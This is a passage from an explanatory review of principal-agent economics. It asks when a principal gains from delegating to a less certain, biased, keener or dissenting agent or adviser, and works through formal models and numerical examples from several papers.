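Once the principal's prior exceeds about 0.94, the best agent for her does not investigate either. More doubtful agents still would, but she would do worse by appointing one. If her prior is 0.95 and she appoints an agent whose prior is 0.6, he will investigate diligently, but she will expect him to be right 88% of the time, compared with 95% if she acts on her own opinion. She should therefore not always appoint the agent who will work hardest.

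### More than two possible decisions

The square-root rule extends to any number of states, each with one right decision. The best agent's odds between any two states are the square root of the principal's odds between them. He ranks the states in the same order as she does, but his odds between them are closer to even.

Suppose one of three farms has caused a food poisoning outbreak and the agency can close only one. The minister gives the farms probabilities of 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14, a ratio of 16 to 9 to 4. The best agent gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22, a ratio of 4 to 3 to 2.

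If information is as hard to obtain as before, a like-minded agent never closes the third farm, because he thinks it too unlikely a source to be worth checking. When the first farm is to blame he closes it 92% of the time, and when the second is to blame he closes it 59% of the time. The best agent closes the right farm 83% of the time when it is the first, 67% when it is the second and 33% when it is the third. The minister's chance of a correct decision is 71% with the best agent, 69% with the like-minded agent and 67% with an agent who thinks all three farms equally likely to be the source.

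Senkov proves that the best agent never considers fewer options than the like-minded one. The chapter takes this as support for diverse views in organisations such as firms, research teams and political parties. But the model has only one decision and one best agent, a moderate version of the boss. An organisation would need varied staff only if it faced varied problems, or if its leaders held different opinions on different questions. The chapter also cites work finding that diverse groups can decide worse when they have to agree.

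### A bias in preferences that has the same effect

The agents so far have differed from the minister only in their beliefs, whereas the ally principle is about preferences. The result also applies to the principle because different preferences can produce the same behaviour. Senkov proves that when every decision is either right or wrong, any pattern of choices a principal can get from an agent with different beliefs is also available from one who shares her beliefs but favours certain decisions.

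In the additive example, the minister could appoint an agent who also starts at 0.7 but gets some extra satisfaction from allowing a product. If a correct decision is worth 1, the ideal size of that satisfaction under the formula is about 0.18. The minister would ban the additive if harm were more likely than not, while the agent would ban it only if the probability of harm were above 0.59. His reluctance makes him less sure which decision he wants, so he investigates more and has the same error rates as the unbiased agent whose prior is 0.60.

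Here a principal gains from an agent who would sometimes decide differently from her on the same evidence. Xu found that greater misalignment never helps if the agent's evidence stays the same. The two results are compatible because misalignment helps here only by changing which evidence the agent collects.

The principal needs an agent who is unsure what to do, which may differ from being unsure about the facts. An agent who is nearly certain that the additive is safe could be the best choice if he also has a strong enough taste for bans. With more complicated payoffs, differences in beliefs and differences in tastes are no longer exactly equivalent, and the right bias in preferences can serve the principal strictly better than any difference in beliefs.

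### How much depends on the price of information

If entropy is used to measure the cost of information, the same study costs a confident agent less than a doubtful one, because the confident agent has less uncertainty to remove. But a laboratory charges the same fee whatever its client believes, so the case for a doubtful agent would be weaker if it depended on this property.

Senkov replaces entropy with two measures under which a study costs the same whoever runs it. The channel capacity cost equals what the study would cost, under entropy, the person who could learn most from it. The log-likelihood ratio cost depends on how sharply the results distinguish one state from another. Neither version of the model has a simple formula, so the chapter solves each numerically at two levels of information cost. In all four cases the best agent's prior lies between 0.5 and the principal's, unless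 the principal's opinion is extreme. The square-root rule does not hold under either measure. Its answer is the same whatever information costs, but under these measures the principal delegates to an investigating agent less often when information is more costly.

The agent's freedom to choose what to look into matters more than the exact price. Suppose he must pick a single level of accuracy for both harmful and safe additives. Everyone who investigates then picks the same level. If that level is 85% and costs 0.10, anyone with a prior between 0.25 and 0.75 will investigate. A minister with a prior of 0.8 strictly prefers any of these people to someone who shares her view, but she has no reason to prefer a candidate at 0.7 to one at 0.5.

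In some models, including Ball and Gao's, the agent chooses how hard to search and finds either the whole truth or nothing. Suppose that succeeding with probability e costs him e²/2. The like-minded agent chooses e = 0.3 and the undecided one chooses e = 0.5. If an agent who finds nothing bans the additive, the minister's chance of a correct decision is 0.79 with the like-minded agent and 0.85 with the undecided one. The undecided agent is the best available. The case for a partly convinced agent therefore applies to open-ended inquiries in which the investigator decides which leads to follow. If a fixed protocol determines what he examines, a completely undecided agent is at least as good.

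The model also treats all wrong decisions as equally wrong. If the agency were setting a limit on a continuous scale, an agent's prior could shift every decision a little, and he would have more ways to depart from what the minister wants. The authors leave that case open. Their finding that the principal can keep the final decision and still follow the agent's recommendation also relies on decisions being either right or wrong.

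### Who pays, and whose belief is right

All of the advantage comes from the minister's indifference to the agent's effort. If she counted that effort as her own and valued it using her own prior, it would be 0.080 for the like-minded agent and 0.112 for the best agent. Subtracting these from their chances of a correct decision would leave 0.720 for the like-minded agent and 0.711 for the best agent, so the ally principle would hold again.

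The authors keep the assumption that the principal bears none of this cost, which they interpret mainly as the mental effort of the person investigating. The assumption suits a salaried official who reads reports in the evening, but it is less suited to an agency whose inquiries use the ministry's budget or delay a decision the minister needs. Senkov adds that the principal may be able to investigate too, but the result requires that doing so would cost her more than it costs the agent.

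The authors also assume that the principal can observe each candidate's prior, and concede that this may be too strong. They defend the assumption by arguing that experts build reputations by taking public positions. As motivation, they cite Walter Heller, who helped to design Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty and also argued for restraint in spending, and Paul Volcker, whom Ronald Reagan nominated for a second term as chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1983 despite a clash over policy. Both men's views were well known, but neither example establishes that the adviser was less certain than the president rather than of a different opinion, or that being less certain led him to investigate more.

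Candidates who know what the minister is looking for may also profess more doubt than they feel. Honest errors of judgement matter less if they are small. If she aims for a candidate at 0.6 and could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, her chance of a correct decision is still 0.80. If she aims for a like-minded candidate with the same margin of error, her chance is 0.82 or 0.70, depending on which way she errs. But a larger mistake can do more harm. If a supposed moderate really starts at 0.4, her chance is 0.73, and her loss relative to choosing the like-minded agent is three times the most she could have gained by choosing a moderate.

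The model treats the candidates' disagreement with the principal as a plain difference of opinion and assumes that nobody learns from anyone else's prior. But if the candidate at 0.6 is less certain because he knows of a study that she has not read, his doubt is evidence, and she should revise her own 0.7 before she uses the formula. The model leaves out this possibility because it would add signalling to the problem. Candidates could also infer something about her information from being chosen.

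Her belief also determines the score by which she ranks the agents. If additives like this one are in fact harmful half the time, the like-minded agent will be right in 70% of cases and the agent at 0.6 in 78%, a much larger advantage than she expected. If they are harmful 90% of the time, the like-minded agent will be right in 90% of cases and the other in 87%. An agent who is less certain than the principal therefore also partly protects her against her own overconfidence, but can be right less often than the like-minded agent if she was not confident enough.

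## The case for a small bias when the agent's options can be limited

One of the minister's candidates investigated more because his taste for allowing additives left him less sure which of two decisions he wanted. A constant bias has no such effect on an agent with full discretion over a contaminant limit, which can fall anywhere on a scale. Suppose he starts out as ignorant as the minister and thinks every level of harm between 0 and 1 equally likely. If he learns the state, θ, he chooses θ + b and loses nothing. If he learns nothing, he chooses 1/2 + b, his best guess at what he wants, and his loss is (1/2 + b − θ − b)². The b cancels, so his average loss is 1/12, the same as the minister's when she decides alone. Learning the state is therefore worth 1/12 to him whether his bias is 0 or 0.4, and he works exactly as hard as an unbiased agent who finds the work equally unpleasant. His bias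 raises the minister's expected loss by b² without making him work any harder.

A cap on the agent's decisions slightly reduces the value to him of learning the state. Gao (2019), in *Essays in Microeconomic Theory*, calculates this value under the cap that would be best if the agent already knew the state, and finds that it falls as the agent's bias grows. At a bias of 0.1, the cap is 0.9 and learning is worth 0.081 instead of 0.083, because an agent who discovers severe harm cannot fully act on it.

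Ball and Gao, whose article appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2024, found a different restriction that can turn a small bias to the principal's advantage. In their model she first fixes the delegation set. The agent sees it and chooses an effort e, which is his probability of learning the state, and she cannot observe whether he succeeded. Effort costs him c(e), and each further unit costs more than the last, so he works until the cost of a little more effort equals Δ, the value to him of learning the state:

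c′(e) = Δ

If the minister wants more effort, she has to raise Δ, either by making knowledge more useful to the agent or by making ignorance worse for him.

### Forbidding the safe choice

Take a perfect ally over the limits first. If he learns nothing, he and the minister both want a limit of 0.5, which can never be wrong by more than half the scale. Suppose she forbids every decision less than r away from 0.5. An ignorant agent must now choose 0.5 − r or 0.5 + r, and his expected loss rises from 1/12 to 1/12 + r². An informed agent suffers much less, because the ban affects him only when the state lies near the middle. Averaged over all states, it costs him (2/3)r³. The value of learning becomes

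Δ = 1/12 + r² − (2/3)r³

With r = 0.1, this is 0.093 instead of 0.083, so he investigates more. In *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (2005), Szalay had shown that a principal may want to forbid such intermediate options even when she and the agent would agree on the best decision once they knew the facts.

But the ban hurts the minister as much as it hurts the ally. She also wants 0.5 when the ally fails to learn the state, so her expected loss in that case is higher by r² too.

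An agent with a bias of 0.04 would choose 0.54 if he learned nothing, while the principal would still choose 0.5. She can forbid everything between 0.5 and 0.58, which rules out his preferred choice but still allows 0.5. The two edges of the ban are equally far from 0.54, and Ball and Gao assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, so he chooses 0.5. He is worse off than with a free choice, which gives him a reason to investigate, but she gets the decision she would have made herself.

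### Why the gain outweighs the cost

The proof compares an unbiased agent and a slightly biased one under equivalent bans. Suppose the minister's best rule for the unbiased agent forbids decisions within r of 0.5, and under this rule the agent learns the state with probability e. For an agent with a small bias b, she can move every permitted decision up by b. This agent's preferences are also shifted up by b, so learning is worth as much to him as to the unbiased agent, and he chooses the same effort.

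If he fails, he takes the lower edge of the ban, 0.5 + b − r. The unbiased agent would have chosen 0.5 − r, so the minister's decision is now wrong by r − b on average instead of r. Her expected loss falls by

r² − (r − b)² = 2rb − b²

If he succeeds, his decision is higher by b in every state than the unbiased agent's would have been. The unbiased agent's errors around the gap are too low as often as they are too high, so they cancel out, and the upward shift costs her b² on average. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities, her net gain is

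(1 − e)(2rb − b²) − eb² = b[2r(1 − e) − b]

This is positive for any bias below 2r(1 − e). The gain is first-order because it is roughly proportional to b, and the loss is second-order because it is proportional to b². With r = 0.1 and e = 0.7, a bias of 0.01 brings a gain of 0.0006 from the first term and a loss of 0.0001 from the second.

The argument needs r to be above zero, which means that the minister would forbid some middle decisions even to a perfect ally. Whether she would depends on how readily he responds. Let e₀ be the effort of an unbiased agent with full discretion. A narrow ban raises the value of learning by about r², and this raises his effort by about r²/c″(e₀), where c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. Each unit of effort is worth c′(e₀) to the minister, since she and the ally lose the same amount from his ignorance and he has already worked until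 his marginal cost equals that amount. Against this, she loses r² whenever he fails, which happens with probability 1 − e₀. The ban pays if

c′(e₀)/c″(e₀) > 1 − e₀

This is the condition in Ball and Gao's Theorem 3. It requires effort to respond strongly enough to incentives, relative to how often the unbiased agent would fail anyway. The theorem assumes quadratic losses, a constant bias and states distributed symmetrically around their average. If the condition holds, the principal strictly prefers an agent with any sufficiently small bias to an unbiased one.

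### The size of the advantage

Ball and Gao illustrate the theorem with states spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the cost function

c(e) = κ[(1 − e) ln(1 − e) + e]

where a larger κ makes learning more costly. Under this function the agent learns the state with probability 1 − exp(−Δ/κ), and the condition holds when κ is below 1/12. An unbiased agent with full discretion would then learn the state more than 63% of the time, so the theorem covers agents who are already fairly diligent.

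The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At κ = 0.1, a ban on middle decisions would not be worth imposing on a perfect ally, and the minister's expected loss with him is 0.0362. With an agent whose bias is 0.04, banning decisions between 0.42 and 0.66 reduces her loss to 0.0359. The ban does her less harm with this agent, so it can be worth imposing on him even when it would not be worth imposing on a perfect ally.

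The best bias for the principal depends on κ but never exceeds about 0.045. With the best cap, she gains from delegating to an informed agent at any bias below 0.5. An agent can therefore be closer to her than she would like only if the agent's bias is in the lowest 9% of that range, and even then only for some values of κ.

At κ = 0.08, the best bias is about 0.036. The table uses the model's formulas to compare a perfect ally with an agent who has this bias, at this κ.

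| Agent's bias | Forbidden decisions | Chance he learns the state | Minister's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.65 | 0.0294 |
| 0 | between 0.383 and 0.617 | 0.70 | 0.0300 |
| 0 | between 0.419 and 0.653 | 0.67 | 0.0303 |
| 0.036 | none | 0.65 | 0.0307 |
| 0.036 | between 0.419 and 0.653 | 0.70 | 0.0287 |

With full discretion the ally is better. A wide ban makes him work harder, but the minister loses more from it than she gains. A very narrow ban would help, but too little to change the figure of 0.0294. A ban of the same width as the wide one, centred on the biased agent's favourite decision, gives her the smallest loss in the table. It also rules out her own favourite, 0.5, but the biased agent chooses 0.419 when he is ignorant, which is closer to 0.5 than the ally's 0.383 would be.

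The third row shows a problem with extending the argument that proved the ally principle when both agents knew the state. In that case, the minister could give the closer agent the other agent's list and be no worse off. Here the ally investigates less under that list, because the fallback of 0.419 is closer to the 0.5 he wants than to the 0.536 the other agent wants. In an early version of the model, Gao remarked that more bias always hurts the principal if the list stays fixed. The published article corrects this. When the list has a gap, a less biased agent may gain less from learning, and the lost effort can outweigh his better decisions.

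However, if the permitted decisions form an unbroken range, less bias is strictly better for the principal. A biased agent can therefore be better only if the rule forbids middle decisions and allows decisions on both sides of them. A law that sets only a maximum or a minimum leaves no such gap. In the uniform example, the best list of permitted decisions always has this gap when the bias is at most 0.25. For larger biases, an unbroken range may be best, depending on the cost of learning.

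The advantage of bias in the table is about 0.0007. Ball and Gao say it equals what the principal would lose if an informed agent had a bias of 0.027 instead of none, and they find that the advantage is largest when κ is between 0.07 and 0.08. The minister loses 0.083 if she decides alone. Delegating to the ally reduces that loss by 0.054, and choosing the ideally biased agent instead reduces it by less than 0.001 more. An unbiased candidate who found investigation just over 2% less burdensome would serve her equally well.

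She could also easily choose an agent whose bias is too large. At a bias of 0.07 the agent is already slightly worse for her than the ally, even if she redesigns the list for him, and at 0.1 her expected loss is 0.032. Her extra loss from choosing that candidate would be more than three times what she could have gained from the ideal one. Ball and Gao suggest that a politician may do better with a policy adviser whose political preferences differ from her own. On these figures, the difference would have to be small, and she would have to know its size and direction.

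### Where the result may not hold

The minister again gains only if she ignores the cost of the agent's effort. If she counted that cost as her own, her total loss in the example would be 0.052 with the ally under full discretion and 0.056 with the biased agent under the ban.

As Ball and Gao acknowledge, their intuition also requires a positive probability that the agent learns little about the state, because the whole benefit of a bias comes from what he does when he is ignorant. Gao's dissertation works through a cost function, κe²/2, under which the agent can be certain of learning the state at a finite cost. With κ = 0.09, a perfect ally with full discretion learns it 93% of the time. If the minister forbids decisions within about 0.084 of the middle, he learns it every time, and her expected loss is only 0.0004. A bias would only add to her loss, because she never has to carry out the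 punishment and so cannot gain from making it less harmful to her.

The authors think it is less essential that the agent learns the state exactly. They believe, but do not prove, that the benefit would survive if he learned it only imperfectly. They leave open what happens when he can choose what kind of information to gather, as the agent in *Optimally Biased Expertise* does. His choice would then depend in a complicated way on the list of permitted decisions, and the formula for Δ would no longer summarise his incentives.

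The minister also has to know the agent's bias to place the ban. Gao's dissertation leaves uncertainty about the bias to later work. Suppose that, in the example, she expects a bias of 0.036 and forbids decisions between 0.419 and 0.653, but the agent's bias is actually −0.036. If he learned nothing, he would prefer to choose 0.464, so having to choose 0.419 instead is only slightly worse for him. He therefore investigates little more than he would with full discretion, and her expected loss is 0.033, compared with 0.029 if she gave an ally full discretion.

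The principal may find it harder to keep to the rule than to design it. In three cases out of ten, the biased agent in the example learns nothing and must set a limit of 0.419, though both he and the principal would prefer 0.5. If he then admitted that he had found nothing and asked for an exemption, both would gain if she granted it. But an agent who expected the exemption would lose less by learning nothing, so he would investigate less. Ball and Gao assume that the principal can commit to the list, so in their model she holds the agent to 0.419 anyway.

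## The case for an agent who cares more or who must persuade

The minister can also make an agent work harder without forbidding any decisions, by appointing someone who minds bad decisions more. Return to the contaminant limit, with full discretion and an agent who starts out ignorant. Multiply his loss from a decision by w, which measures how much he cares, and suppose that learning the state with probability e costs him ke²/2. Learning it saves him w/12 on average, whatever his bias, so he chooses

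e = w/(12k)

and the minister's expected loss is

b² + (1 − e)/12

If k is 1/6, the agent's chance of learning the state is w/2. The table compares an ally with three other candidates, including two "zealots" who care 1.6 times as much about the decision.

| Candidate | w | Bias | Chance he learns the state | Minister's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| Biased, no keener than the ally | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.052 |
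| Biased zealot | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.027 |
| Unbiased zealot | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.017 |

The biased zealot serves the minister better than the ally does, and would with any bias up to about 0.158. An unbiased zealot would be better still, so between two equally keen candidates she should choose the closer one, as the ally principle says. If she gives no weight to the agent's effort, an agent who cares more also has an overall objective closer to hers, because he gives effort less weight relative to the decision.

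The example supports choosing a more distant agent only if people who care a great deal also tend to be biased. Suppose bias rises with keenness according to b = (w − 1)/6, so that every agent with w above 1 is biased. The minister's best choice is then an agent with w = 1.75 and a bias of 0.125, and her loss is 0.026. She always benefits from some extra keenness here, because a small bias adds so little to her loss.

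### Officials who will learn the job

Keenness and bias may well go together in public agencies. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, point out that the staff of an environmental or workplace safety office are unlikely to be a random sample of the population. They model who will take the trouble to become an expert in such an office when the expertise is worth little elsewhere.

An official chooses a policy, and the result equals that policy plus a random shock, which he can foresee only if he has invested in expertise. The legislature wants a result of 0 and sets the range of policies he may choose from. "Slackers" care only about pay, while "zealots" also care about policy and want a higher result than the legislature does. The legislature cannot tell the two types apart when hiring, cannot pay for expertise directly, and offers less than officials could later earn elsewhere.

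A slacker never becomes an expert, because expertise takes effort and brings him nothing he values. A zealot, unlike a slacker, values discretion, so he may become an expert if he expects enough discretion to use what he learns and enough job security to keep using it.

Suppose the shock is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, the legislature wants a result of 0, and a zealot wants 0.2. If the legislature fixes the policy at 0, the result misses the legislature's target by 0.5 on average. If it lets an expert zealot choose any policy between −0.8 and 0.8, the average miss is 0.18. An expert slacker who used the same range to serve the legislature could reduce the average miss to 0.02, but no slacker would have become an expert.

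A zealot is more willing to become an expert when his job is secure. Suppose half of all recruits are zealots and outside work pays 0.1 more. Under Gailmard and Patty's condition, a zealot who is certain he can keep his job will accept a learning cost of up to 0.59. If he has only an even chance of keeping it, the limit is about 0.53. Secure tenure therefore helps motivate officials to learn in this model, although critics of the civil service blame it for idleness. The incentive weakens when zealots are common, since an official can leave for better pay and rely on a like-minded successor to become an expert in his place.

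The legislature in this model tolerates the zealots' disagreement but would prefer that they agreed with it, because, as Gailmard and Patty note, it would then have experts who served its aims exactly. When the two sides disagree, the legislature has to choose between officials who know a lot and push their own policy, and officials who know little and have no discretion. It will prefer the latter when there is little uncertainty to resolve or the disagreement is large. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) extend the analysis to pay and promotion rules that separate the two kinds of official, and find that the right rules depend on whether private employers value the expertise.

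### Sympathy and hostility towards clients

An official may care about the people he deals with rather than policy. In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, Prendergast (2007) argues that some agencies should employ people who favour their clients more than the principal does, while others should employ people hostile to them.

In the model, which Prendergast's 2004 draft sets out in full, an official investigates whether a client deserves some benefit. The principal wants accurate decisions and minds both kinds of mistake equally. The official's concern for the client is v, which is negative if he is hostile. His private gain from greater accuracy is proportional to

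v × [β₁(1 − ρ₁) + β₀(1 − ρ₀)]

Here β₁ is what a deserving client gains when the official correctly grants the benefit instead of refusing it. β₀ is what an undeserving client gains from a correct refusal, and it is negative if he wants the benefit anyway. ρ₁ is the chance that a supervisor corrects a wrongful refusal, and ρ₀ is the chance that a supervisor corrects a wrongful grant.

If the bracket is positive, clients benefit on average from accurate decisions, so a sympathetic official works harder. If it is negative, clients benefit on average from mistakes, so a hostile official works harder. The illustrative figures below assume that supervisors correct 40% of wrongful refusals but only 10% of wrongful grants, because clients complain about refusals but not about undeserved benefits.

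| What the client may receive | β₁ | β₀ | Bracket | Who works harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | Sympathetic official |
| A medical test | 1 | −0.5 | 0.15 | Sympathetic official |
| Escape from a traffic fine | 1 | −1 | −0.30 | Hostile official |
| Escape from a tax audit | 1 | −1.5 | −0.75 | Hostile official |

A patient wants heart surgery only if he needs it, so a doctor who cares about him wants the diagnosis to be right. A tax cheat wants to escape an audit even more than an honest taxpayer does, so an inspector who sympathises with taxpayers has little reason to find out who is cheating. The medical test is a closer case, because if patients understood their condition well enough to get 60% of wrongful refusals reversed, the bracket would fall to −0.05 and the hostile official would be the better choice.

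Prendergast's draft cites a 1964 survey in which 83% of social workers saw service to clients as an important goal of their organisation, while 9% named an obligation to taxpayers or help for the general public. It contrasts them with police officers, whom ethnographers describe as suspicious and isolated from the public. The contrast fits the theory, but it does not show that anyone hired police officers for their suspicion, which could also have come from years of dealing with suspects.

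The theory favours such extreme officials because, under its assumptions, their bias affects only how hard they work. The principal can see whatever evidence they find and can insist that they act on it. If a hostile inspector could suppress evidence in a taxpayer's favour, the principal would have to weigh that harm against the benefit of the inspector's diligence.

She may also have trouble hiring the officials she wants. If applicants know their own feelings but she does not, and those feelings vary widely enough, the job attracts people from both extremes. For example, if she wants welfare rules enforced strictly, the job will draw applicants who like enforcing them and applicants who want to help clients get around them, while people with moderate views go elsewhere. Higher pay can make the problem worse by attracting people who care little either way.

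### A zealous agency head and a reviewer

A president can observe more about a candidate to run an agency than a welfare office can about a junior recruit. Bubb and Warren (2014), in *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review*, explain why presidents might choose agency heads whose views are more extreme than their own. In the 2012 draft's model, an agency head searches for new opportunities to regulate, such as an unregulated pollutant, and decides how strictly to regulate any he finds.

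In simplified units, the president values a rule of strictness s at s − s²/2, so her ideal strictness is 1. A head who gives weight k to the benefits of regulation values the same rule at ks − s²/2, so he sets s equal to k. If k is 1.5, his rules are 50% stricter than she would like. But he also values each rule more, so he searches harder.

If the cost of searching rises with the square of effort, the head's chance of finding a pollutant is proportional to the value he puts on the resulting rule. Suppose an ally, with a weight of 1, finds a pollutant 20% of the time. The president's expected payoff is then highest with a head whose weight is 1.5, who finds one 45% of the time. Each of his rules is worth a quarter less to her than the ally's would be, but her expected payoff rises from 0.10 to 0.17.

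The president can do better by separating the search from the decision. In the United States, the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews major rules that agencies propose. In Bubb and Warren's model, a reviewer sets the final strictness, so the agency head's preferences no longer distort it directly. The president then wants the most pro-regulatory head available. The table uses an assumed weight of 2 for this candidate.

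| Arrangement | Strictness of the rule | Chance of finding a pollutant | Value of a rule to the president | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally searches and decides | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Head with a weight of 1.5 searches and decides | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Head with a weight of 2 searches, ally reviews | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Head with a weight of 2 searches, best reviewer decides | 1.22 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

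The best reviewer leans slightly towards regulation, because the head searches harder if he expects stricter rules. But an ally as reviewer gives the president nearly the same payoff. She does well to give the power to decide to someone whose views are close to her own, and the job of searching to an enthusiast.

As in the contaminant example, the president benefits from the head's keenness but not from his distorted weighing of costs and benefits. A head who cared 2.25 times as much as the ally about both benefits and costs would search as hard as the head who puts a weight of 1.5 on benefits. He would also choose the president's preferred strictness, so her payoff without any reviewer would be about 0.23 instead of 0.17. Bubb and Warren's candidates differ only in their weight on benefits, and a higher weight raises both effort and bias.

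Review works less well if the head can hide what he knows. Suppose a pollutant is equally likely to be mildly or severely harmful, and the best rule for a severe one is three times as strict. A reviewer with a weight of 1.2 would set a strictness of 1.2 for a mild pollutant, 3.6 for a severe one and 2.4 if she did not know which it was. A head with a weight of 2 wants 2 for a mild pollutant, so he conceals that it is mild and gets 2.4. A head with a weight of 1.7 wants 1.7, which is closer to 1.2 than to 2.4, so he tells the truth. The president should choose a head moderate enough to share such information if it matters a great deal, but accept some concealment in return for the extra effort of a head who cares more if it matters little.

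Which way the agent should be biased depends on the task. A president who mainly wants to loosen existing rules needs an agency head who will search for rules to loosen, so she may do best with one who is more hostile to regulation than she is. Bubb and Warren infer that policy will swing further from one administration to the next than the presidents' own views do.

Bubb and Warren illustrate the theory with American appointments. When Richard Nixon wanted to revive the Federal Trade Commission, which is largely outside presidential control, its new chairman removed 18 of its 31 most senior staff within six months. The next chairman gave two senior posts to activist Democrats with the White House's consent. Barack Obama chose Lisa Jackson, a self-described environmentalist, to run the Environmental Protection Agency and Cass Sunstein, a proponent of cost-benefit analysis, to run OIRA. In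 2011 OIRA blocked the agency's stricter ozone standard. Both cases fit the theory, but Bubb and Warren acknowledge that they would also fit if presidents appointed activists to please their supporters.

### Advisers who want to change the principal's mind

When a principal keeps the final decision, an adviser who thinks she is mistaken has another reason to work. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) study an adviser who shares the principal's aims but has a different prior belief. He can put effort into looking for evidence, and he can hide what he finds but cannot forge it.

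Suppose the minister's best guess for the right strictness of a limit is 50 points, and an adviser's is 60. Each is unsure of that guess, with a standard deviation of 10, and a study of the question would have an error of the same size. Each would therefore move halfway from their own guess towards the study's result.

Without a study she will choose 50, which the adviser thinks is 10 too low on average. He expects a study to come out at about 60 and move her to 55, which would halve their disagreement. With quadratic losses, this persuasion is worth 10² − 5² = 75 to him. The study is also worth 50 to him because it reduces uncertainty, which is all a like-minded adviser would gain. (The minister expects the study to come out at about 50 and move the adviser to 55. Each thinks the evidence will persuade the other.)

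The drawback is that he will hide mildly unwelcome results, though he will disclose very unwelcome ones. Suppose she would choose 50 if he reported nothing. If the study came out at 40, she would choose 45 if she saw it, but he would want 50, so he would say he found nothing. If it came out at 20, she would choose 35 and he would want 40. He would show her that study because 50 would be much too strict even for him.

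She allows for this by choosing slightly less than 50 when he reports nothing. Che and Kartik call this the prejudicial effect. It gives the adviser another reason to find evidence he can show her, because reporting nothing now moves her decision further from the one he wants.

The minister must weigh greater effort against less candour. Suppose that the effort needed to find a usable result with probability p lowers the adviser's payoff by 100p², and p cannot exceed 0.9. A like-minded adviser finds a result 25% of the time, which reduces the minister's expected squared error from 100 to 87.5. An adviser whose best guess is 55 finds one 37% of the time. She expects him to hide about a quarter of his results, but her expected squared error is still lower, at 82.5.

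Che and Kartik prove that, in this model, she always does better with some difference of opinion than with none. When the difference is small, halving it cuts the persuasion benefit to about a quarter and the harm from hidden results to about an eighth, so the benefit must exceed the harm when the two are close enough to agreement. They do not conclude that she should seek the strongest possible disagreement. If she doubts the adviser's competence, for instance, she may dismiss results that surprise her, and an adviser with very different views would foresee that and make less effort.

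The result is weaker for differences in preferences, the kind of difference the ally principle concerns. An adviser who shares the minister's best guess but always wants a limit 10 points stricter does not expect a study to move her toward the limit he wants. He works harder only to avoid the suspicion he would face if he reported nothing, and when the bias is small, the harm from the results he hides is about as large as the benefit of his extra work. In Che and Kartik's numerical example, the principal's payoff first falls as the adviser's bias grows. It exceeds her payoff with an unbiased adviser only once the bias is about twice the standard deviation of her own belief.

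An adviser is most useful when he differs from the minister in opinion and differs in the opposite direction in taste. Suppose his best guess is 60 but, for any given level of harm, he wants a limit 5 points laxer than she does. After a study, the two differences cancel and he wants what she wants, so he hides nothing. Before the study, he wants 55 when she would choose 50, so he hopes to persuade her. He finds a usable result 37.5% of the time, and her expected error is 81.3, the lowest so far.

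### What changes if the adviser decides

An adviser who receives the power to decide no longer has to persuade anyone. If he learns nothing, he acts on his own opinion, and the minister has to accept that decision. A study is then worth 50 to him, as it is to a like-minded person, and he finds a result only 25% of the time. With the adviser whose best guess is 55, the minister's expected error would be 108, which is worse than the 100 she could expect by deciding without help.

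Che and Kartik prove that the ally principle holds for a principal who delegates the decision, so she should choose a like-minded agent. They also prove that she would do better still to keep the decision and take advice from someone who disagrees with her slightly.

By contrast, in a well-known 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, giving an agent authority makes him take more initiative. Both sides in that model agree on what to do if nobody learns anything, so authority cannot make the agent complacent. Dessein's finding that delegation often works better than advice also rests on different assumptions, since his expert already knows the state of the world and cannot prove what he knows.

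Che and Kartik's adviser chooses how much effort to put into gathering information but not what kind to gather. *Optimally Biased Expertise* raises the objection that a persuader free to choose his evidence would probably gather different information instead of more. The paper does not prove this, but the earlier example of the food additive, which the minister thinks is harmful with probability 0.7, shows how it could happen. An adviser who is sure the additive is safe could commission a lenient test that passes every safe additive and 43% of harmful ones. If the additive passes, the minister's probability of harm falls to 0.5, just low enough for her to allow it. The adviser sees no need to pay more for a stricter test.

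By her own estimate, the lenient test is worthless. When the additive fails, she bans it and is certainly right, but when it passes, she has only an even chance of being right. Overall she expects to be right 70% of the time, the same as if she had banned it without a test. She would benefit from the adviser's wish to persuade her only if she specified the test herself or insisted on a stricter one.

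### Making an adviser earn a hearing

Advisers often have only their word to offer. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016), in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, show that a slightly biased expert may nevertheless give the principal more precise information than she would have gathered for herself at the same cost. In their model, the state lies between 0 and 1, and the expert learns about it by running trials, each of which succeeds with a probability equal to the state. After n trials, the expected squared error of the best estimate is

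1/(6(n + 2))

If each trial costs 0.005, a principal who investigates for herself stops after four, with an expected error of 0.028. An expert with full discretion would also stop after four. But a principal who can see how many trials the expert runs may refuse to listen unless he runs enough. If she ignores him, she chooses 1/2, and he loses as much from the decision as if nobody had investigated. To avoid that, he would run as many as 14 trials, which would cut her expected error to 0.010.

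The agent must also report the results honestly. After 14 trials, one more success changes the principal's best decision by 1/16. He gains nothing by exaggerating by one success if his bias is at most half of that, about 0.03. American courts use a similar threat when they exclude an expert witness whose testimony lacks sufficient facts or data.

If the principal cannot see how much work the expert does, she interprets his messages as if he had done the expected amount. His messages can then lead only to decisions that suit that amount of information, so he does worse if he works less than she expects. This incentive is weaker than when she can see his work, so the result holds under narrower conditions.

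In the example with 14 trials, a bias of up to 0.03 does no damage, but the threat would work just as well on an unbiased expert. The argument supports keeping the decision and setting a standard for advice, but it gives the principal no reason to look for an expert who disagrees with her.

### Leaders whose colleagues tell them the truth

A person may also be worth choosing because of what others will tell him. Dewan and Squintani (2017), in *Leadership with Trustworthy Associates*, study a group whose members each know a little about the state of the world and elect a leader to decide for them. Members can mislead the leader, and will if their aims are too far from his. The leader is therefore better informed when more members have aims close to his own.

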